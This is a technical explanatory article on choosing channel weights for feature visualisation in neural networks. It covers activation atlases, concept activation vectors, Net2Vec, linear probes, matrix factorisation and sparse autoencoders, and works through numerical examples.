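Real networks only partly fit this picture. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) rotated the activations of language models by increasing amounts and measured how well single axes matched axes in other models and recordings from the language regions of human brains. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference. In almost every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible set of axes. This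 is evidence that the axes are not accidents of training, though an axis shared by two models may still mean nothing to a person.

### Directions that score better than channels

Channels can be better than random directions but still not be the best. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for better directions with k-means clustering, which groups activation vectors around a chosen number of centres. Each centre serves as a direction.

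Their interpretability index is the average visual similarity among the five photographs that activate a direction most. Similarity is measured with LPIPS, which is based on the responses of another trained network. To check the index, the team used LPIPS to answer the questions from an earlier experiment, in which people had guessed which of two photographs would strongly activate a neuron. Its answers matched people's reasonably well in early layers, with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers, so the team used only an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

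The k-means directions scored higher than the layer's 256 channels, a sparse autoencoder, and several standard ways of decomposing data. Using 128 or 512 centres instead of 256 made no difference. The advantage was largest when the team judged similarity by colour and smallest when they judged it by object class.

The index somewhat favours k-means because the method places its centres where many activation vectors lie close together, so the highest-scoring photographs are likely to look alike. Similar photographs also do not show that the network uses the direction. Still, the result fits with the rotation experiment. Random directions are usually worse than channels, but a direction chosen from the data can be better than both.

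The width of a layer also matters. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two networks on handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both classified 99.0 per cent of test digits correctly. They optimised images for randomly selected neurons and for averages of real activations. In the narrow network, both kinds of image looked like digits. In the wide network, single neurons gave unreadable images, while averages gave clear digits and separated fours with a closed top from other fours. With small colour photographs, averages in a wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the way they faced.

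Gilboa and Gur-Ari had expected that a few neurons in the wide network would still respond to natural-looking images, but they found no sign of any. They judged the images by eye, and averages of real activations would be expected to produce more realistic images anyway. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, 16 times as many as mixed4c, and if the pattern holds in larger networks, its single neurons would also be worse starting points for the search.

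### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since turned to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, and to whether the usual scores can tell these from random ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, came close to repeating the 2013 comparison, though on language models. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted kinds:

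- One kept the directions that rebuild the activations fixed at random values.
- One let those directions move, but only to within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.
- One fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and learned only the threshold and the rebuilding directions.

On an automated interpretability score, the restricted models reached 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90.

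The experiment shows that a high score is poor evidence of a correct direction, but not that random directions are nearly as meaningful as learned ones. The first two kinds could still learn when each feature should be active, and the score mainly reflects that. The third kind is closest to the 2013 test, because its features respond to whatever lies far enough along a random direction. The team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of them much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them the most common.

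*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the finding in its title, which is even more troubling because a transformer with random weights has learned nothing.

For images, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the standard measures of how interpretable an autoencoder's features are. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a new score that the team had checked in a user study. Experiments with people avoid this problem but cover few of a model's features. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a large earlier study tested 80 features in each of nine models, while a typical model has thousands.

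None of these experiments repeats the 2017 rotation test on a current vision model with human judges, so the share of directions that people would find meaningful is still unknown. That share would depend on whether "meaningful" requires a name, a set of similar photographs or a correct prediction.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas shows only combinations of channels that real images produce, so most of the space doesn't need to be searched. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues) describes the procedure, which works as follows for mixed4c.

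1. Run one million photographs from the ImageNet training set through the network.
2. For each photograph, pick one position in the layer at random, avoiding the edges, and record the activations of all 512 channels there. This gives one million vectors.
3. Lay the vectors out on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep vectors close together on the map if they are close together in activation space.
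4. Divide the map into a grid of square cells.
5. Average all the vectors in each cell.
6. Use each average as a target direction, and optimise one image for it with the cosine-weighted objective.
7. Place each image in its cell. It can be drawn larger where the cell contains more vectors.

A 20-by-20 grid needs at most 400 images, which would take about two hours at 17.3 seconds each. Carter and colleagues report total times from several minutes to several hours. They found that 100,000 photographs were often enough.

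The map for mixed4c has regions for recognisable categories, none of which were given to the algorithm. Animal heads are at the top left, with fur below them, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground. The ground turns into sand, then beaches and open water. Patterns that look like text are on the other side, with people above them. Round fruits form their own group, arranged mostly by colour.

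Other layers have different maps. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals. By mixed4b, people and animals are in separate areas, and later layers divide them further. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate, while mixed5b has a single image that combines them. But the maps of two layers do not line up, because UMAP places each one independently. A feature at the top of one map may be at the bottom of the next, so readers cannot follow a feature through the network by its position in the atlas.

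### What averaging hides

In a 20 by 20 grid, an average cell contains 2,500 vectors, and its image shows only their mean. Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and the other half are (0, 10). Their mean is (5, 5), so the image is optimised to activate both channels equally, although no photograph in the cell did so. The image can also omit a small group. If 95 vectors in a cell come from dogs and five from cars, the image will probably show a dog. Vectors with large activations count for more in the mean, so a few strong responses can outweigh many moderate ones.

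Smaller cells reduce the mixing but produce more images to look through. Carter and colleagues compare choosing a cell size to choosing the bar width in a histogram, and warn that the wrong size can hide important features. The map can also change with UMAP's settings or a different layout algorithm. To check a cell, a researcher can look at the photographs its vectors came from or measure the angles between those vectors.

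Carter and colleagues tried three methods of clustering the vectors in the full activation space, including k-means. Although each centre would then lie among similar vectors, they thought the images looked worse and were harder to interpret than those from atlas cells. This does not contradict the results of Klindt and colleagues, who compared k-means directions with channels, not atlas cells, and judged them by photographs instead of optimised images.

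*The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) reduces the vectors to two dimensions and clusters them, then uses only the ten nearest to each cluster's centre, giving the closest ones the most weight. This keeps stray vectors at the edge of a cluster out of the target, but it also discards most of the cluster, so a rare pattern far from the centre is lost.

### Paths on the map

Neighbouring cells often seem to form a progression. Carter and colleagues traced one path from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, another from a single person to a crowd, and a third along which fruits changed in size and number. A line on the map need not be straight in activation space, so such a path may not correspond to a single direction that could be used to make larger crowds or more fruit.

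If three cells in a row on the map have the mean activations A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), the step from A to B is (−1, 1, 0) and the step from B to C is (0, −1, 1). The angle between these steps is 120 degrees, so the second step partly reverses the first. The point halfway between A and C is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which does not involve the second channel, although B lies between A and C on the map.

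Carter and colleagues note that they drew their paths afterwards, on the flat map, and do not know how the paths run in the original space. One could check this by subtracting the mean of the first cell from that of the last and calculating how far each cell in between lies along the difference. If the values rise steadily and the cells stay close to the line between the two means, a single direction may describe the change. Otherwise, the path is still a useful list of targets, but each target needs its own weights.

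### What never appears on the map

An atlas contains only activations from the photographs used to build it. If few of those photographs show microscopes, microscopes will take up little or no space in the atlas, even if the network has a good direction for them. The images of people in mixed4c had uniform skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from the photographs in ImageNet.

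Under the same restriction, an atlas would include an unusual combination, such as the black-and-white mosaic described earlier, only if enough photographs had activated both of its channels. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the atlas loses this ability to combine parts. An atlas made from activations after the rectifier also cannot contain directions with negative weights, such as the (1, −1) that separated the cat from the car, unless whitening introduces them.

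A map can also cover a single feature, as in Hamblin and colleagues' maps of channels in mixed3b. They started with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the 10,000 in which the preceding layer most strongly influenced the chosen channel, whether it raised or lowered the activation. They then arranged the photographs by the pattern of that influence and averaged within grid cells, as in an ordinary atlas. This leaves out everything unrelated to the channel, so the grid has more room for the different ways of activating or inhibiting it, but one must already know which channel to study.

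### Browsing, searching by example and searching by text

Browsing a map suits someone who does not know what the network contains. It can reveal a category that nobody would have thought to look for, along with the categories near it. It is a slow way to find something specific, and failing to find it proves little, because the averaging may have hidden it.

To search by example, a researcher runs a photograph through the network, selects the position that shows the object of interest, and ranks the atlas cells by how closely their average activations point in the same direction as the activations at that position. The search requires no words, which helps with visual details that are hard to describe. Carter and colleagues imagined using atlases to search large image collections for the same reason. But a photograph of a dog on a lawn may lead to cells that represent grass, so it helps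 to use several photographs of dogs in different settings.

The same approach works for directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. These directions form a list instead of a continuous space, but the list is still far too long to look through, so some kind of search is essential. One autoencoder trained on CLIP's image vectors, which have 1,280 numbers each, learned 81,920 directions. About 26 per cent of them never became active, which leaves 60,620. Looking at each of these for five seconds would take a person 84 hours, and they form about 1.8 billion pairs.

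Starting from an example image shortens the search considerably, because an average image activates only about 60 of the autoencoder's features. Many of these are closely related, such as several features for cats, so a public demonstration of the autoencoder groups the active features with k-means and lets the user adjust each group as a unit. It illustrates them with pictures from an image generator that takes CLIP vectors as input, so some of the detail in the pictures must come from the generator.

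Searching by text needs a label for every direction, and the search can be only as good as the labels. *Network Dissection* can label channels, but only with concepts from Broden's list. Chiaburu and colleagues say that later tools such as CLIP-Dissect and MILAN either need a prepared list of concepts or give broad descriptions that do not locate the feature in the image.

Their own method labels a feature and then tests the label. A captioning model first describes each patch of an image. A language model receives the captions from five images that strongly activate the feature, along with each patch's activation, and proposes what the patches have in common. A language model then uses this label to predict the activations in ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.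 A search tool could use such scores to rank doubtful labels lower. However, the label can contain only what the captions mention, and the team found that patch size greatly affects the result.

Labels and example photographs can also fail to distinguish features that usually appear in the same places. If striped textures are usually orange, for example, a stripe feature and an orange feature will have similar photographs and labels. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) addresses this with RecSAEI, a tool with a public demonstration. It changes an image's internal representation along one learned direction and then reconstructs the picture. If the stripes change and the colour stays the same, the feature probably concerns stripes. The researchers report that this separated such features in several datasets and image encoders. The check is too slow for a person to apply to 60,000 directions,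 but it is practical for the few that a search by text or example returns.

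## How can the weights be chosen to reach a specific feature?

Searching by example or by text returns only directions that someone has already computed. A researcher who wants a different feature can compute new weights from the activations that images produce in one layer. The methods for doing this require different amounts of information:

| What the researcher supplies | Method | What the weights capture |
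|---|---|---|
| Images labelled for a concept, sometimes with its outline | Concept activation vectors, Net2Vec | What separates the concept from everything else |
| A group of images | Cluster-based weighting | Channels that are unusually active in the group |
| One image and a number of parts | Non-negative matrix factorisation | Channels that are active together in that image |
| A large set of unlabelled images | Sparse autoencoder | Recurring patterns that add up to the activations |

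### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). A researcher finds a CAV for stripes with the following steps.

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Some of the team's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations *h* of one layer.
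3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It learns weights *v* and a constant *b* that make *h*·*v* + *b* positive for striped photographs and negative for the others.
4. Use *v* as the target direction.

The vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, so moving along it is the most direct way to cross from "random" to "striped". The constant *b* is the same for every image, so it can be left out of the objective.

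Kim and colleagues optimised images for the vectors of knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged by eye that the images matched the concepts. They also ranked photographs of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, and the top three showed pinstripes. The vector had apparently encoded suits and ties from its example photographs, so an image optimised for it could contain them too.

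The vector also depends on the comparison photographs. If the researcher compares stripes with dots and meshes instead of random photographs, the vector loses much of what these textures have in common.

Any two sets of photographs produce a vector, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. Each time, they measured the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector would raise the class's logit. They kept a concept only if this share differed consistently from one half. The test shows that a direction matters to the zebra class, but not that it means "stripes".

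A simpler method uses the same photographs but subtracts the mean activations of one set from those of the other, which can give a different result. Suppose channel 1 responds to both stripes and fabric, while channel 2 responds only to fabric. Two striped photographs give activations of (5, 0) and (13, 8), and two without stripes give (0, 0) and (8, 8). The means are (9, 4) and (4, 4), so their difference is (5, 0), which puts all the weight on channel 1.

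But channel 1 alone cannot separate the two sets, because plain fabric activates it at 8 and one of the striped photographs only at 5. The classifier that leaves the widest gap between the sets uses the direction (1, −1), along which both striped photographs score 5 and the others score 0. The image for this direction should show stripes without fabric, while the image for (5, 0) may show both. Whitening has a similar effect. If both sets have the same spread, the best linear classifier uses the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the channels' covariance matrix.

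### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, fitted weights to the outlines of concepts. They used the labelled images from *Network Dissection* and worked mainly with AlexNet. As in that study, each channel *k* has a threshold *T*ₖ that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. The predicted outline contains every position where

*w*₁[*a*₁ > *T*₁] + *w*₂[*a*₂ > *T*₂] + … > 0

Each bracket is 1 if the channel is on (its activation is above the threshold) and 0 if not. With weights of 2, 1 and −1.5, a position scores 0.5 if only channels 1 and 3 are on, which places it inside the outline, and −0.5 if only channels 2 and 3 are on, which places it outside. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labelled outlines. A second version predicts only whether an image contains the concept, using each channel's average activation.

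On average, the fitted weights did better than the best single channel, and up to four times better for some colours. To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and trained again. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, outlines were most accurate with about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 50 channels for most categories but only 15 for scenes. The layer's 256 channels form about 10²⁵ possible sets of 16, too many to test one by one, and fitting the weights avoids that search. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-channel version as a baseline.

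Fong and Vedaldi studied these vectors using photographs and outlines, and warned against looking only at the photographs with the strongest activations. The weights need some adjustment before they can serve as a target direction, because an on/off value has no useful gradient and the optimiser has to work with the raw activations instead. Dividing each weight by its channel's threshold would keep channels with large activations from dominating.

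### Accurate classifiers that miss the concept

Researchers often judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier, or linear probe, sorts new photographs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that this is a poor test. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 photographs with each object and 50 without it. For a 224-pixel image, this layer has 2,048 channels at 7 × 7 positions, so a probe with a separate weight for each channel at each position has 100,352 weights to fit to 100 photographs. Every probe separated its training photographs perfectly, but countless other directions would have separated them perfectly too.

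The team then trained a second probe for each object without showing it the object. For horses, they collected 50 photographs that contained no horse but that the original probe had classified as horses. They labelled these as horses and trained a new probe to separate them from ordinary photographs without horses. Across all the objects, these false-positive probes classified 74 per cent of test photographs correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the originals and 50 per cent for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for an object was 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

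Some of this similarity follows from the design, because the original probe was used to select the photographs for the second. The shared evidence may also include real parts of a horse's appearance rather than just background. A cow misclassified as a horse, for example, has legs and a coat. Even so, if a probe trained without photographs of horses can reach 74 per cent, 81 per cent is weak evidence that a vector represents horses.

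To see what the vectors contained, the team optimised images for

(*h*·*v*) / ‖*h*‖

They had scaled *v* to length 1, so this is the cosine similarity alone. It does not reward strong activations, which is why Hamblin and colleagues multiplied it by the dot product. With random transformations to suppress static, the images still showed exaggerated features of the objects, although some were hard to interpret.

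The image for the car probe contained vegetation and pieces of road, as did the one for its false-positive probe. The team therefore removed the part of the car vector that lay along the false-positive vector *u*:

*v* − (*u*·*v*)*u*

At a cosine similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes 38 per cent of the squared length of *v*. The road and vegetation were much fainter in the new image. The subtraction may also remove real parts of a car if the false positives share them.

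Labelled outlines offer another way to reduce the background. At each position, the team took a weighted sum of the activations, which gave a map of the evidence for the object. They then trained the weights to make this map match the outline, much as Fong and Vedaldi had done. The resulting images showed boats with less water, cars with less road and horses with less grass, but the objects themselves changed too. The classifier's car vector favoured wheels, which are good evidence of a car, while the outline-trained vector favoured shiny metal, which covers more of the car.

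The table compares probes that use one weight per channel, averaged over all objects. In the harder test, the team replaced each photograph's background with an unrelated image.

| How the team chose the weights | Correct on normal photographs | Correct with new backgrounds | Positive evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
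| Outlines | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Equal mix of classifier and outlines | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

When the background no longer helps, the method that is worst on normal photographs performs best, but none of the methods is far above chance. The pasted images may look unnatural, which could explain part of the drop. The last column is also hard to judge by itself, because some objects are small and a unit outside the outline can still respond to the object through its wide receptive field.

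In the team's tests, the difference of means and the classifier usually produced indistinguishable images, although the stripes example shows that the two methods can differ. The difference of means did well with few photographs but improved little with more, because one unusual photograph hardly changes an average.

Using one weight per channel generally worked better than using a separate weight for every position. Some of the position-specific probes for buildings relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps to detect sky. The team found this by mapping where the evidence came from, and noted that other kinds of visualisation do not easily reveal it. A probe may therefore rely on such a shortcut even if its optimised image looks like a building.

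### Weights from a group of images

A researcher may have images that seem to belong together but no name for what they share. Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, had this problem with a network that sorted small images of white blood cells into two types. They arranged the images on a flat map according to their activations and used a clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, to find groups on it. For each group, they calculated one weight per channel:

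*w*ᵢ = ReLU((*m*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the median activation of channel *i* in the group, *M*ᵢ is its median over all images, and *s*ᵢ is its standard deviation over all images. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Finally, they scaled the weight vector to length 1.

With three channels, the calculation might look like this:

| Channel | Group median | Overall median | Standard deviation | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Final weight |
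|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last step divides by √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06. If the group medians were used as weights instead, channel 1 would get 0.996 and channel 2 only 0.08. Subtracting the overall medians removes what the group shares with all the other images. An activation atlas without whitening leaves this shared part in.

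But the formula corrects for scale only once. In a plain weighted sum, raising channel 1 by one standard deviation adds 20 × 0.24 ≈ 4.9 to the score, while the same change in channel 2 adds only 2 × 0.97 ≈ 1.9. The optimiser can therefore still raise the score more through channel 1, although channel 2 is what distinguishes the group. Dividing by the standard deviation a second time would give contributions in the intended ratio of 0.5 to 2. Whitening does this when the channels are uncorrelated.

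The formula discards all information about channel 3. It cannot express that a group is distinctive because something is missing, whereas a classifier could give the channel a negative weight. The formula also treats each channel separately, so it may count the same evidence several times if several channels respond to it.

Webb and colleagues made images for groups in the third and ninth convolutional layers. They found single-channel images hard to interpret beyond the sixth layer, where a few similar patterns dominated. They attributed this to the later layers representing the difference between two similar cell types, which may not look like anything a person would recognise. If so, better weights would not make the images clearer.

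### Matrix factorisation

With non-negative matrix factorisation, a researcher needs only one image and has to decide how many groups of channels to look for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies it to InceptionV1. For a layer such as mixed4d, the activations form a table *A* with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each channel. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to *A*:

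*A* ≈ *PG*

Each row of *G* is a set of channel weights that can serve as a target direction. The matching column of *P* gives that group's strength at each position. With six groups, the two tables contain 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488.

For example, suppose three positions have the activations (6, 3, 0), (2, 1, 4) and (0, 0, 8). Two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), rebuild them exactly:

| Position | Activations | Strength of (2, 1, 0) | Strength of (0, 0, 1) |
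|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 4) | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 8) | 0 | 8 |

The factorisation separates the mixture at the middle position into its parts, which an average of the three positions would not do. Because no values can be negative, one group cannot cancel another. Olah and his co-authors thought this made the groups more independent and meaningful, but the description less efficient.

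A researcher can also factorise the attributions instead of the activations, so that the groups describe what contributed to the network's decision. Webb and colleagues took the activations that one cell image produced in their network's second convolutional layer, split them into six groups, and made an image for each group.

The main drawback is that the groups fit only one image, so each image needs its own factorisation. Two images of dogs may each have a group that looks like "ear", but with different weights. Real activations rarely divide as neatly as those in the example, and using too few groups will merge features that a person would want to keep apart.

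### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike matrix factorisation, a sparse autoencoder learns one set of directions for many images. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder uses these to rebuild the activations as *h*′:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*)),  *h*′ = *Dz* + *b*

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and *b* is a learned constant vector. Training minimises

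‖*h* − *h*′‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many features. Suppose one feature of strength 5 leaves an error of 1, while two features of strength 4 leave an error of 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.0, so training pushes towards two features, which give the lower total. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 3.5 and 4.2, so it pushes towards one. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *K* strongest features. Some dictionaries are trained across several layers, but the basic kind covers just one.

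Each feature therefore has two sets of channel weights. Its row of *E* determines what activates it, and its column of *D* determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In the earlier example, a cat gave the activations (3, 0) and a car gave (3, 3). An autoencoder could rebuild them with a cat feature that adds (1, 0) and a car feature that adds (1, 1). To give each feature the right strength, the encoder must compute *h*₁ − *h*₂ for the cat feature and *h*₂ for the car feature.

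| Weights for the cat feature | Score for the cat | Score for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, (1, −1) | 3 | 0 |
| Decoder, (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Maximising the encoder's output produces an image of what activates the feature. Using the decoder direction as the target instead may produce an image of a car. Before the rectifier, the encoder's output is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the usual objective works without changes. After the rectifier, an inactive feature has no gradient, so the optimiser cannot start from an image that leaves the feature at zero.

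The decoder direction can also be used without optimisation, by adding it to the activations while a network runs. This is known as steering, and it shows how the feature affects the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) asked a language model connected to CLIP's image encoder for a love poem. As they raised the value of a "pencil" feature in the encoder, the poems became more and more about pencils. A feature's effect on the output may differ from what activates it.

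### Images of learned features

In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik trained autoencoders on the 512 channel averages just before the final layer of ResNet-18, a network tuned to recognise ten classes. The encoder had no rectifier, so each feature was a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant. Flovik optimised an image to maximise this sum, while penalising large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. For one feature, the random starting image developed circles and then the texture of a golf ball.

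Reducing the network's use of a "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and barely affected the other classes, so these features mattered to the network. However, the class logits are also weighted sums of the same 512 averages. An image for the golf-ball class might look much the same, so the example does not show that an autoencoder can reach features a class logit cannot. Without a rectifier, features can have negative values. Flovik ranked them by average size, ignoring sign, so for a feature that is strongly negative on its class, the optimiser would have to minimise the sum instead. On CIFAR-100, features overlapped more, and one was strongly active for babies, boys and girls.

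Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised features of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it in many small steps, working on a compressed version of the picture. They used an existing autoencoder for one layer. A feature can play different roles at different steps, so for each feature they chose up to three steps at which it was most often among the 20 strongest.

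At each chosen step, they optimised the compressed picture to maximise the encoder's output. They used the decoder direction only to steer the generator when making a starting picture. They needed this start because optimising from random noise produced static for every feature and raw channel they tried.

For comparison, they also visualised single channels of the same layer:

| Target | Optimised images | Highest activation | Normal activation |
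|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers | 14.3 | 3–5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one step, noise at the others | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Learned feature 9984 | Strokes from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | 3–4 |

Another learned feature produced human figures at two of its three steps. The raw channels reached very high activations but did not produce clear pictures, so weak activation was not the cause of the unclear pictures.

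Feature 9984 is the most useful case because the optimised images suggested an interpretation that neither the dataset pictures nor steering made obvious. The dataset pictures that activated it had no object or texture in common, only a diagonal composition, which is easy to overlook. Steering produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal, so the starting picture is unlikely to explain the result.

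The researchers judged all the images by eye. They tuned their settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 learned features, adjusting the regularisation separately for the two groups. For one feature, stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into cables, which matched the feature's dataset examples. Most of the clear images come from channels and features numbered well above 30, and the researchers gave no success rate for a random sample.

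### Do people find learned features clearer?

Pach and colleagues tested learned features with people, using photographs instead of optimised images. They trained autoencoders on several layers of a CLIP image encoder and gave each feature a monosemanticity score. The score is the average similarity between pairs of photographs, measured by another network, with more weight on pairs in which both photographs activate the feature strongly.

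Each question in the user study showed the 16 photographs that most strongly activated each of two features, and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered three times. The majority agreed with the score on 79.0 per cent of questions. Agreement rose from 55.7 per cent when the scores were nearly equal to 93.5 per cent when they were furthest apart.

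The best neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best learned features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90 per cent of its features scored higher than the neurons.

However, the gap is partly due to sparsity. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show parrots, any two parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A feature that is active only for parrots scores 0.8. A neuron with an activation of 1 for parrots, 0 for one other photograph and 0.5 for the rest scores about 0.0003, because nearly all the weight falls on the other pairs. The score first rescales activations to run from 0 to 1, which leaves these unchanged. Yet the same ten photographs activate both most strongly, and an image optimised for either might show a parrot. The study is good evidence that the score matches people's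 judgement of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, but it did not test whether optimised images are clearer for learned features.

### Missing and divided concepts

If a sparse autoencoder found every feature of a layer, a researcher could look up the right weights. But autoencoders fail to reconstruct part of the activations, which suggests that they miss some features. One of Pach and colleagues' autoencoders, limited to an average of 20 active features per image, accounted for 66.8 per cent of the variation in the activations. Raising the limit to 50 increased this to 74.9 per cent but made the features less focused. A concept represented in the variation that an autoencoder misses may have no corresponding feature in it.

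In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues examined autoencoders with 65,536 features each. They measured whether each feature matched a word or phrase and whether steering with it changed the output as expected. Only 12 to 20 per cent of features scored above average on both measures, depending on the model. For one model, the share rose from 19 to 29 per cent when the cut-off for steering was based on the original neurons instead of the average.

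A feature with a low score can still be meaningful. For example, a feature for diagonal compositions might match no entry in a word list but produce a clear image. Removing a feature that scored low on both measures also increased the reconstruction error about four times as much as removing one that scored high on both. A researcher who looks only at features with good labels therefore misses much of what the layer represents.

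Many features may also never be used. In two of the designs Kulkarni and colleagues tested, 81 and 87 per cent of features did not respond to any input. A third design, which learns nested sets of features, had only four unused features but scored slightly lower on both naming and steering.

Another problem is feature splitting, in which a broad concept has no single feature because training divided it into narrower ones. An autoencoder for a language model may have features for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose an algebra problem needs a general mathematics direction at strength 3 and a perpendicular algebra direction at strength 2. Using both adds 5λ to the loss. A single feature along their sum can give the same reconstruction at strength √13 ≈ 3.6, which adds only 3.6λ.

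To visualise mathematics, the researcher would have to add the narrower features together, which again requires choosing weights. One feature may dominate the image, as a bell pepper crowded out the candles. Kulkarni and colleagues suggested studying whether splitting also explains the missing concepts, but did not test this.

The set of features can also change between training runs. Flovik trained ten autoencoders that differed only in random starting points and data order, and each learned a different set. Suppressing the main feature for a class had almost the same effect in all ten, so the differences may matter little for controlling a network. They matter more for visualisation, because two researchers with the same network and data could have different directions to choose from.

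To fill the gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues used labels again. They discarded the features with low scores and added new ones for concepts on a user's word list that no remaining feature covered. Two of their models had 1,329 added concepts in common, though a discarded feature may have covered some of these weakly. The new features need no labelled photographs, because another CLIP model estimates how well each image matches each word and the encoder learns to reproduce these estimates.

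For one model, this raised the average naming score from 0.154 to 0.244 and the steering score from 0.198 to 0.261. The naming score also improved when measured with other CLIP-like models. But if CLIP associates open water with boats, the new boat feature probably will too, and its image may contain as much water as one from an ordinary classifier.

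## How can objectives from different layers be combined?

The methods described so far fit weights to the activations of one layer. An objective can also combine several layers, because the optimiser needs only the gradient of each term with respect to the image. The simplest combination is a weighted total,

λ₁*f*₁(*x*) + λ₂*f*₂(*x*) + …

in which each *f* is an ordinary objective for one layer, such as the mean activation of a channel, and each λ is its weight.

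A notebook in Lucid, a code library for feature visualisation, combines objectives from two layers of InceptionV1. It adds channel 111 of mixed4b ("large fluffy" in the code comments) to channel 476 of mixed4a ("art"), each with a weight of 1. After 512 steps, the printed scores were 791 for the fluffy channel alone, 1,147 for the art channel alone and 1,273 for their sum. An image that activated both channels as strongly as their separate images did would have scored 1,938, so the two seem to compete.

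The total of 1,273 does not show how much each channel contributed. The art channel could have contributed its full 1,147 and the fluffy channel only 126, in which case the image would show almost nothing but art. The same total could also come from the fluffy channel's full 791 plus 482 from the art channel, and that image would be a real mixture.

These scores also come from one run, so they are not a reliable measurement. The art channel alone reached 1,281 in another Lucid notebook and 1,151 in a Lucid tutorial. Its three scores span 134 points, more than the 126 points by which the combined score exceeded its score here.

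Other libraries offer the same kind of sum. *Channel Algebra*, a tutorial for one of them, combines channels from two layers of Inception V3, a later network in the same family, by addition and subtraction. The *Feature Visualization* page in the manual of Xplique, a Python library, combines a class logit with a weight of 1, a whole layer with a weight of 3 and a single channel with a weight of −5. The effect of each weight depends on the scale of its term. If the logit can rise by 20 and the channel can fall by 400, the logit can add 20 to the total and the channel can add 2,000.

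### Why one layer can dominate

The optimiser follows the gradient, so a term dominates if small changes to the pixels change it a lot. Its size alone does not matter, so adding 1,000 to one term would leave the image the same. But a term with large activations usually has large gradients too.

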